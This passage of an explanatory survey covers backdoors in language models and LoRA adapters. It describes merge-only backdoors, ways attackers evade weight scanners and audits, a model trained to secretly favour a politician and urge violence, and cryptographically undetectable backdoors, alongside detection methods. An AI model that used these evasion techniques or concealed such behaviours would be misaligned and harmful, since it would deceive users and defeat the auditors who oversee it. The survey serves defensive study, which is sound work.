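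Whether contributions add or multiply matters when the developer averages the models. Averaging halves each contribution, so the two adapters that add 0.6 give $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, and the merged classifier still classifies the sign correctly. If scores were exactly linear in the weights, an averaged model's margin would be the average of its parents' margins. Negative margins would then average to a negative margin, so averaging could weaken a backdoor but never create one. This rule doesn't hold when contributions multiply. Averaging then gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ where each parent gave zero, which is enough to change the label if the threshold is 0.2. The multiplied effect is also more fragile, because including three clean models in the average would reduce it to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

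Plain averaging can produce a behaviour that no parent shows only if the network departs from linearity. Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on that departure, which grows with the square of the distance between the two models. When the parents are close together, there is therefore little scope for a new behaviour halfway between them, unless the network's features curve sharply over that distance. An attacker who trains the parents can try to create this curvature.

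### Why checking every part is not enough

Many developers would check every part before merging and reject any that fails. In principle, this can catch a dormant backdoor, because one of the parts is faulty. In the threshold example, neither adapter misreads a sign on its own, so even a perfect behavioural test that included the trigger would correctly pass both. Better testing of the parts can't fix this, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined.

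*Runaway Reaction* (2026) argues formally that skills, the add-on abilities people install in AI agents, can each be safe but become unsafe when combined. It also argues that if a combination is safe, every skill in it must be safe. This second claim doesn't hold for merged weights, because merging can dilute one parent's backdoor until it stops working. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) attack federated learning systems in which participants submit an adapter's two thin matrices separately. The attack works because nobody checks the product of the two matrices, which is what changes the model.

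Inspecting the weights of each part might still reveal signs of preparation. In the example, the detecting adapter contains a sticker detector. But a detector that has no effect on behaviour is hard to distinguish from the many other things a network learns in training, and an inspector would also have to know that yellow stickers matter.

### MergeBackdoor

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) demonstrated a backdoor that appears only when models are merged. This differs from the more familiar danger of one bad model spoiling a merge. The method, MergeBackdoor, trains the parent models together towards two opposite goals. Each parent alone should treat an input with the trigger like any other input, while the merged model should give the attacker's answer.

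They tested the attack on the image classifier ViT, the text classifier BERT, and two large language models, Llama 2 7B chat and Mistral 7B. They used six image datasets and six text datasets. They paired classifiers trained for different tasks, so that a developer would have an ordinary reason to merge them. One pair combined satellite images with German traffic signs, another everyday objects with handwritten digits, and a third film reviews with news articles. For the language models, the attacker's parts were two adapters trained on the same dataset.

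Wang and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from the level of random guessing in every parent model to close to 100% in the merged model. Accuracy on clean inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after merging, so it did not reveal the attack.

A rate described as "random guessing" can be well above zero. If the count includes inputs that already belong to the attacker's label, a perfect classifier with ten equally common labels will give that label to a tenth of all inputs, whether or not they contain the trigger. For film reviews, which are either positive or negative, the figure is a half. The jump after merging is therefore smaller for some of the text tasks than for traffic signs, which have 43 labels.

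Wang and colleagues also ran existing backdoor detectors on the models before and after merging. Even the detectors given the most information failed to identify the parents reliably. This is expected of detectors that look for misbehaviour, because the parents by definition show none before merging. The result is more informative about detectors that look for unusual weights or internal activity, since training could have left traces there. A new detector designed for MergeBackdoor might do better.

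The attack takes little computing. The guide to the team's code allows about five hours for each pair of classifiers and 24 hours for each language-model dataset, on a machine with two graphics processors.

Studies from 2026, including work by Li and colleagues and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reported the same pattern in language models, whose safety training held in the separate models but failed after merging.

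#### Does the merging method matter?

An attacker can't choose how the developer will merge the models, so a behaviour that appeared under only one recipe would be a minor threat. Wang and colleagues tried plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. They also varied the scaling of the task vectors, each model's share of the merge, and how many parameter changes TIES and DARE reset to zero. When the merged classifier still performed well on its ordinary task, the backdoor could also keep a high success rate.

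Merging can accidentally protect developers from an ordinary backdoor by diluting it, but they would be unwise to count on a merge setting that removes MergeBackdoor's backdoor and keeps the useful skills.

The backdoor also remained effective when the team added clean models to the merge. In the multiplying example, a few extra models were enough to disable the backdoor, so the training evidently produced a more robust one. But these tests kept both of the attacker's models in the merge. Each parent was trained to work with the other, so a developer who merges only one of them with somebody else's clean model has much less reason to worry.

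### Who supplies the parts

MergeBackdoor depends on the attacker supplying at least two of the parts, which is its main weakness as a practical threat. Suppose a developer picks $k$ adapters at random from a collection of $n$, two of which form the attacker's pair. The chance of picking both is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)} .$$

If a developer picks five adapters at random from 20, the chance of picking both halves of a split backdoor is 20/380, or about 5%. If the attacker had uploaded two adapters with a complete backdoor in each, the chance of picking at least one would be about 45%. Splitting a behaviour over two parts therefore loses the attacker most of their victims, and it is worthwhile only if developers check the parts well enough to catch complete backdoors.

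An attacker can influence which components developers combine. They could publish two adapters from accounts with no visible connection, with each adapter's description recommending the other. They could also publish the merged model and name its parents, so that a user who checks the parents finds nothing wrong with either.

MergeBackdoor requires the attacker to control every merged model. Chen and colleagues identify this as a limitation and report a version for language models in which the attacker supplies only one parent. They tested it on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, merging each with one or two clean models that other people had fine-tuned. If the result holds more widely, the odds in the example return to 5 in 20, the same as for a single ordinary backdoor, and the attacker no longer has to steer anyone towards a second file. Chen and colleagues count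 more than 160 merges of one Qwen model, so a popular model can end up in many combinations that its maker never planned.

Such a part would work with partner models the attacker has never seen, whereas the attacker has to design a planted vocabulary entry for a known base model. The evidence for this so far covers three base models and a handful of partner models, all fine-tuned from the same base as the attacker's model.

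### Counting the combinations

If checking the parts isn't enough, someone could try to check the combinations. A collection of $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the number of combinations of two or more is

$$2^n - n - 1 ,$$

because each part is either in or out, and the count leaves out the empty selection and the $n$ single parts. For 20 adapters that gives 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations. At one minute per test, the pairs would take a little over three hours and all the combinations about two years.

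Testing only pairs would miss a behaviour split across three adapters, and there are 1,140 ways to choose three from 20. If each adapter in a merge can have one of three coefficients, the number of possible merges rises to about 1.1 trillion. Real collections are also larger than 20. An earlier study found 958 usable adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which form 458,403 pairs, and the number of larger combinations has 289 digits.

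These totals somewhat exaggerate the difficulty, because one large merge tests many pairs at once. Any given pair appears in 262,144 of the 1,048,555 combinations of 20 adapters, or about a quarter. Ten combinations drawn at random would have about a 94% chance of including the attacker's pair at least once. If the behaviour still works when other models are merged in, as MergeBackdoor did in the tests with added clean models, a tester with the right trigger would probably find it quickly. But a typical random combination contains about ten adapters, and dilution or interference among so many could hide a behaviour that works in a merge of two.

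### Testing only the combination in use

A simpler reply to the combinatorial argument is that users only need to know whether their own merge is safe, not whether a million possible merges are. A company that ships one merge of five adapters has one model to test. Wang and colleagues also recommend a safety check on the merged model.

The reply is correct, but it leaves the testing to whoever assembles the final model, who may be a hobbyist or a small company with less expertise than a platform such as Hugging Face. The platform can't certify an adapter as safe for every possible merge, so its approval gives little assurance that a model built with the adapter is safe.

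Testing the combined model also works only if the combination is fixed. Changing a coefficient or updating one adapter produces a different model that needs its own test. The test should cover the model in the form in which it will run, since compiling it for a particular device can also activate a behaviour. A service that lets each customer switch on any selection from 20 adapters has, in effect, deployed all 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. It could instead offer a short list of tested combinations, though this would give customers less choice.

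Testing the finished model is a good way to find behaviours that need no secret trigger. A few dozen ordinary prompts would have exposed many of the planted vocabulary entries, and a standard set of harmful requests would expose merged models like those Li and colleagues built. The same test catches accidental damage to a model's safety training.

When a merge fails, the developer can look for the cause by rebuilding it without each part in turn, which takes five rebuilds for a merge of five parts. If the cause is an ordinary backdoor, the failure should stop only when the backdoored part is left out. If the cause is a MergeBackdoor pair, the failure should stop when either of the two parts is left out, even though each passes every test alone. A developer who finds such a pair should distrust both files.

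A secret trigger is much harder to test for. If a merged model behaves correctly on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, but this puts no limit on its failure rate when the trigger is present. Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words yields 125 trillion three-word phrases, and the trigger may not be a phrase.

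However, merging removes the attacker's special advantage, because the behaviour now exists in a single model, where a detector can look for it. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector that flags suspicious requests to a language model, on 100 harmful requests with the trigger and 100 without. They measured its performance as AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen request with the trigger as more suspicious than one without, which is 50% for guessing.

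| Model | Untouched base model | Attacker's model before merging | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 50% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 57% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 75% | 51% | 100% |

BEAT performed close to chance at detecting triggered requests on the attacker's models, but very well on the merged ones. It scored 71% and 75% on two base models with no backdoor, which suggests that it reacts partly to the trigger's odd wording and that the true improvement is smaller than a comparison with 50% implies. Half of the test requests contained the real trigger, so BEAT could help a company notice an attacker using the backdoor on a running service. It is less useful to a developer who wants to check a model for backdoors before release and has no triggered requests to test.

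A developer who doesn't know the trigger would need a detector that works without it, and preferably without any of the attacker's data. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean samples, and found that they fail on most pre-trained models. A merged model that passes such a scan may still contain a backdoor.

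## Finding a backdoor by testing behaviour or reading weights

A defender's chance of finding a backdoor depends heavily on what they can access. A company that rents a model through an online service can only send it inputs and read the answers, while one that downloads the model can also read its weights and record its internal activity as it runs. If the backdoor came in an adapter that still exists as a separate file, the company can limit its search to the weights that the supplier trained, leaving out billions of others. With a clean reference, meaning a trusted model that does much the same job, it can look for inputs on which the two models differ. With the training data, it can look for the poisoned examples, which contain both the trigger and the planted response.

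Someone who downloads an adapter from Hugging Face usually has the separate file and a trusted base model, but no training data.

### Reading an adapter's weights

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that classifies adapters without running the model, so it needs neither the trigger nor test prompts. The researchers expected a backdoor to leave a more concentrated pattern in the weights than a real skill does, because a backdoor is a simple rule (if the trigger is present, give this response).

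The scanner first multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices to rebuild the weight change $\Delta W = BA$ for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in a single layer, the 21st. It then computes the singular values of each change, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. With a rank-16 adapter, each change has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and the software can compute them from a 16 by 16 matrix without building the full $\Delta W$.

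Next, the scanner computes five statistics for each matrix. Two measure size: the largest singular value, and the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. Two measure how unevenly the singular values are spread:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j \quad\text{with}\quad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k} .$$

The concentration $E$ is the largest singular value's share of the total, and the entropy $H$ is high when the singular values are nearly equal. For example, hypothetical singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09. A backdoor should produce singular values more like the first set. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of $\Delta W$ are far larger than the rest.

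The scanner computes five statistics for each of four matrices, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The scanner flags any adapter that scores above a threshold.

An earlier version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used 500 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. Its detector was 97% accurate and wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean adapters. For the latest version, the team fitted a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. They tested each detector on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters not used for fitting, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

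The result is strong, but the test was rather easy because the new adapters had the same two triggers as the old ones, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates. The test also used few clean adapters. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, and even zero false alarms on the 150 from all three base models only rules out rates above about 2%.

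The statistics that best separated clean from poisoned adapters differed between base models. Kurtosis alone had an average AUROC of 98% on Llama (guessing gives 50%) but only 79% on Gemma. The two measures of size were weak on every base model, at 57% to 65%.

The weights of some Llama adapters revealed the planted response, a word beginning with "HACK". The team mapped the main direction of one weight matrix's change to vocabulary tokens and listed the 20 closest. A "HACK" token ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but rarely made the list when 1% were.

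The scanner ignores the feed-forward matrices, which is a serious gap because the most effective backdoor adapters in LoRATK changed only those matrices. If an attacker merged one of these with a clean adapter that changes attention matrices, the scanner would compute the same 20 numbers as for the clean adapter alone. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scanner. An attacker who did could try to spread the planted change over more directions, though this might weaken the backdoor.

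### Adapters unlike the training examples

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested weight scanners on attacks missing from the scanners' training data. They used a public library of 13,300 adapters, mainly those for Llama 2 7B. Their own scanner, Z-PEFT, also feeds singular-value statistics into logistic regression, but it keeps much more detail by computing 16 statistics for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) in every layer.

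Each scanner was trained on three ways of planting a backdoor and tested on a fourth. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. PEFTGuard is an older detector that feeds the raw weight changes into a neural network. The last column shows results for the early version of the scanner by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Early weight scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
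| Inserted sentence | 94.9 | 80.2 | 36.6 |
| Rare words | 92.6 | 82.2 | 44.5 |
| Sentence structure | 91.0 | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 98.9 | 88.4 | 60.2 |

The early scanner was 97% accurate on one collection of adapters but, on average, did no better than guessing on the library. Unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole reason, because it also did badly when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, scoring 45% for rare words and 41% for sentence structure. It used only five numbers, all from one layer, and the library's adapters change only two of the four attention matrices. The latest version keeps the matrices separate and might do better.

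Z-PEFT also did worse on some attacks and adapter types it hadn't trained on. Its AUROC was 99.9% on new adapters of familiar kinds, but 63.5% on one unfamiliar attack on instruction-following models. It fell to 26.3% on AdaLoRA adapters when the team left them out of training. AdaLoRA gives some matrices a higher rank than others. An AUROC that far below 50% means Z-PEFT usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The paper's accuracy figures are also inflated for all the scanners, because the team set the thresholds using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set.

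Lelle had the same problem with a simpler statistic. Lelle measured the size of the change an adapter made to each matrix, corrected for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied across the adapter. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this variation separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC fell to 65% because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoned examples did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the AUROC was 56%, although the average size of the changes separated the six adapters perfectly.

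The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Correcting for rank is easy because the adapter's configuration file lists it. Adjusting the threshold for a new base model takes more work because it requires training a new set of clean and poisoned adapters.

### Probing the behaviour

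Lelle's behavioural detector needed no such recalibration. It puts many openings before real prompt injections and counts how often the adapter calls them "benign". A high average rate suggests a backdoor that responds to many openings, while a single opening with a rate far from the rest suggests a backdoor with a narrow trigger. The thresholds from Qwen 1.5B also worked on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, though the Llama test involved only four adapters. This is probably because an error rate means the same thing for any model, whereas the typical size of a weight change varies between base models.

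The detector works best when some of the openings share words with the trigger. It separated the calibration adapters perfectly with that overlap, but without it the AUROC was about 92%, and the detector caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. It did worse on the longer trigger that claimed an administrator's authorisation. None of the standard openings resembled that trigger, and the search for a single outlying opening failed completely. Reading the weights avoids this difficulty, so Lelle recommends using both methods.

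Lelle also knew which wrong answer to look for, which is easy when a model has only two possible answers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a defender always needs to know which behaviour to look for. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes a language model switch languages. The phrase works much like a trigger, so a detector that looked for any phrase with a large effect would find many harmless ones. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

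### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of trying a fixed list of inputs, a defender can search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, does this one label at a time. For a label $y$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier $f$ give that label to every test image:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_x L\big(f(x \oplus t),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i| .$$

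As before, the mask $m$ and the pattern $\delta$ make up the trigger $t$. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier gives the label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. A patch might have to cover most of a stop sign before a clean classifier labels it "speed limit", while a patch about the size of the yellow sticker would be enough for the backdoored one. A label that needs a far smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious.

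Later versions need less from the defender. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's outputs to search broad families of triggers for the one with the highest attack success rate. It smooths this rate so that candidates close to a working trigger score higher than those far from one. Neural Cleanse also needs clean images, which a company that has only the model file may lack. *DISTIL* (2025) instead generates candidate triggers with a pre-trained image generator. It adds random noise at each step to keep the search from settling on an adversarial pattern that would also fool a clean classifier.

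Detectors that need no clean data have done well in their developers' tests. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* points out that such tests have rarely included pre-trained models. This is a large omission because developers who reuse a model almost always start from a pre-trained one. The paper's benchmark found that existing methods fail on most pre-trained models. The researchers improved these methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They then added convergence speed (how quickly an optimisation settles) as a signal, which helped them trace the cause of those weaknesses and build a better detector. They say that some backdoors still evade detection.

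#### Triggers for language models

The label-by-label search doesn't scale to language models. A sign classifier may have 43 labels, but each token of a language model's answer is one of more than 30,000 options. The trigger is also made of words, which a search can't adjust in small steps as it can pixels.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. The team, at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates a user message and a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. Many of the resulting texts closely resemble poisoned examples, including the trigger.

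The scanner then collects strings that recur in these texts, places each one before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model gives little attention to the trigger's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. Its output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor forces a particular response, and differs sharply from its output without the trigger.

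The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model the team examined, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was effective on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. It worked less well on backdoors that produce insecure code, because the code is different each time, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six such models. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers planted as ownership fingerprints. The scanner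 relies on the model having memorised poisoned training examples, and there are none to memorise if an attacker writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did in image classifiers.

Hughes and colleagues had much less success without leaked text to start from. They planted backdoors in a few hundred language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor did. They used an optimiser to search for a phrase that would make each model answer harmful requests. It never found the planted trigger, though it found plenty of phrases that worked. These were ordinary jailbreaks, which clean models are vulnerable to as well. Another method recovered the trigger 42% of the time by also measuring how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests.

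However, these backdoors did leave traces. The models were easier to jailbreak in general, and their scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 percentage points. Together with the memorised examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues extracted, these traces suggest that ordinary backdoors are easier to detect than Hughes and colleagues' own argument implies, although some specially constructed ones are provably undetectable.

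Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that trigger reconstruction and trained classifiers were both worse at detecting backdoors when the attacker trained on the poisoned data either more or less intensively than usual. An attacker can therefore make detection harder without knowing which detector the defender will use.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

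Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search for behaviour that nobody has described in advance by comparing the suspect model with a clean reference. To make the reference, they take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The defender then runs both on a separate set of prompts and looks at where the models differ most.

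In one test, the backdoor made Qwen2.5 7B quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on the trigger prompts, and 3.7 above it on prompts that were merely similar. A defender who read the prompts with the largest differences would notice the theme without knowing the exact trigger. Microsoft's approach was less useful for this sort of backdoor, which responds to meaning instead of a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

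The method ranks prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor, and some prompts will come top even for a clean model. It also needs prompts that are close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts by hand to their collection of 518, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a backdoor triggered by the tag "DEPLOYMENT" scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

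### Checking an adapter before merging it

Merging an adapter into the base model makes its backdoor harder to detect. With the adapter $BA$ attached to a base matrix $W_0$, an internal vector $h$ produces

$$W_0 h + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A h .$$

As an invented example, suppose the base model's contribution to the output is usually about 100 and varies by 10 between prompts. The adapter's contribution is usually 1 but jumps to 10 when the trigger appears. Someone who monitors the adapter separately will notice this tenfold jump, but if they have only the merged matrix, they can measure only the total, which rises from about 101 to 110, within its ordinary variation.

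Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the short vector $Ah$, which exists only while the adapter is separate. They run some ordinary prompts first and select the 5% of the adapter's attachment points where activity varies least. At each selected point, they calculate

$$s = M \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right),$$

where $M$ is the greatest activity at any token in the prompt and $\bar a$ is the average over all its tokens. The score is high when a few tokens cause a strong spike, as a trigger tends to. If the average score over the selected points is far above normal, the software rejects the prompt before the model answers.

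On 75 backdoored adapters for five language models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the prompts containing a trigger and few of the clean ones. It outperformed general-purpose defences, which work on the merged model. A developer can't use LoRAScan to check in advance whether an adapter is safe, but a company can use it to block most attempts to trigger a backdoor while it keeps running an adapter it doesn't fully trust.

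A weight scanner can also lose information in a merge. If a developer has merged a single adapter into a known base model, subtracting the base weights recovers the adapter's change almost exactly. A small merging coefficient doesn't hide the shape of that change, because it shrinks all the singular values by the same factor and so leaves their concentration and entropy the same. But if the developer has added several adapters together, subtraction gives only their sum, and the one strong direction of a backdoor may be hard to pick out among the 80 directions of five rank-16 adapters. It is therefore best to scan each part before merging and to test the merged model as well, since some parents look clean until they are merged.

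### Reading the training data

A backdoor can be especially hard to find by questioning a model if its trigger is a kind of situation and its response isn't a fixed text. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to secretly favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take violent or otherwise harmful action. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of similar ones without the trigger, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

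Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, started incriminating answers for them to continue, and had them write both sides of a conversation. These techniques detected nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation was the trigger. When the auditor did know the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most succeeded in 10% or fewer. Petri, an automated auditing agent, couldn't reliably tell the trained models from the untouched ones unless it was given both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the smallest untouched model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits.

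Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Given the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to prompt an investigation. But two ordinary conversations got the top rating in every sample, so a clean dataset would probably produce about two flags as well. When poisoning is rare, the number of flags alone is weak evidence of poisoning. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations, though this is still far less work than guessing a politician and a trigger.

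The numbers are also very small, and conversations that urge political violence are easy to recognise. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use training data that looks innocent, as in subliminal learning. The attacker could also delete the poisoned examples before publishing the dataset.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned. The scanner detects 95% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It then flags 95 poisoned adapters and 1,998 clean ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

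$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\% .$$

If an expert needed an hour to investigate each of the 2,093 flagged adapters, the work would take about a year full-time. A false alarm matters much less to someone choosing an adapter to download, because they can usually pick another one. The scan is useful to them because a flag raises the chance that an adapter is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 20,000.

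The platform could run a second scanner on everything that the first one flags. If the second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 poisoned and 40 clean adapters would remain, and 69% of the flags would be correct. Two weight scanners would probably not be independent, because both could wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless adapter. The errors of a weight scanner and a follow-up behavioural test should be closer to independent.

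A single scanner's false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, its makers would have to test it on more than 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. The latest weight scanner has been tested on 50 clean adapters for each base model.

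## Backdoors that cannot be found, and removal without finding them

Better scanners may not help against some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient program can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

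In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model on past applications and find it accurate. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants the bank would otherwise turn down.

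Formally, an honest training procedure returns a model $h$ that answers 1 or −1. The attacker's procedure returns a model $\tilde h$ and a key, and the key turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell, noticeably better than chance, which of the two procedures made a given model. For black-box undetectability, the program can only send inputs and read the model's answers, like a company that rents a model. For white-box undetectability, it also gets every weight and the training data.

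### A backdoor with a lock

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message. Anyone can check the signature with a public verification key, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

The attacker builds a signature checker into the model, next to the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. In a loan application, the signature could sit in the digits that matter least. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. Honest applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the original and the backdoored model agree on every input that a tester could find. The method works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse,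 and most of modern cryptography also depends on them.

Someone who reads the weights can discover the backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the signature checker. They still can't find an input that triggers it, so a trigger search in the style of Neural Cleanse would fail. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because every new message needs its own signature, whereas a fixed trigger such as a yellow sticker works for anyone who copies it.

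A developer who finds an unexplained signature checker can reject the model. Goldwasser and colleagues think attackers could sometimes disguise the checker, and show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep.

Fine-tuning may not remove the checker. The same paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes any of its weights, whatever the new data. A developer would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, but an attacker might protect only the checker this way. The proof doesn't cover merging. A signature check needs precise arithmetic, so a merge that multiplies its weights by 0.3 would probably break it.

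### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction achieves white-box undetectability, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. One version uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For each row of random numbers $g_j$, the network computes a feature

$$\phi_j(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big),$$

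where $b_j$ is another random number. Training only sets the weights with which the network adds up these features, and the sign of the sum is the answer.

The attacker follows this procedure faithfully, with the client's own data, except when drawing the random numbers. They choose a secret key $k$ and draw each row so that $g_j \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign:

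$$\cos\big(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi t).$$

Features of 0.8 and −0.3 become −0.8 and 0.3, so the sum changes sign, and with it the answer.

This happens whatever weights training produces, so the backdoor is unusually easy to inherit. If a developer keeps the random layer and trains a new output layer for another task, the same key reverses the new classifier's output. Merging wouldn't dilute the backdoor either. If several developers start from the same base model and leave its random layer frozen, their task vectors are zero in that layer, and the merged model contains it unchanged.

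A defender who knew the key could multiply it by each row and see that the fractional parts of the results cluster around one half, whereas ordinary random numbers would give fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the key, the defender has to find one suspicious direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Cryptographers call this problem continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

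Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, so the attack needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference from clean models. The evidence that the backdoor is undetectable is weaker, because a better test might find a difference, and the team did not try to reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems.

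The backdoor also has two weaknesses. Anyone who obtains an input before and after the attacker's change can subtract one from the other to get the key. More seriously, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for such a model without the key, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives the attacker no power that other people lack.

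### Deeper networks

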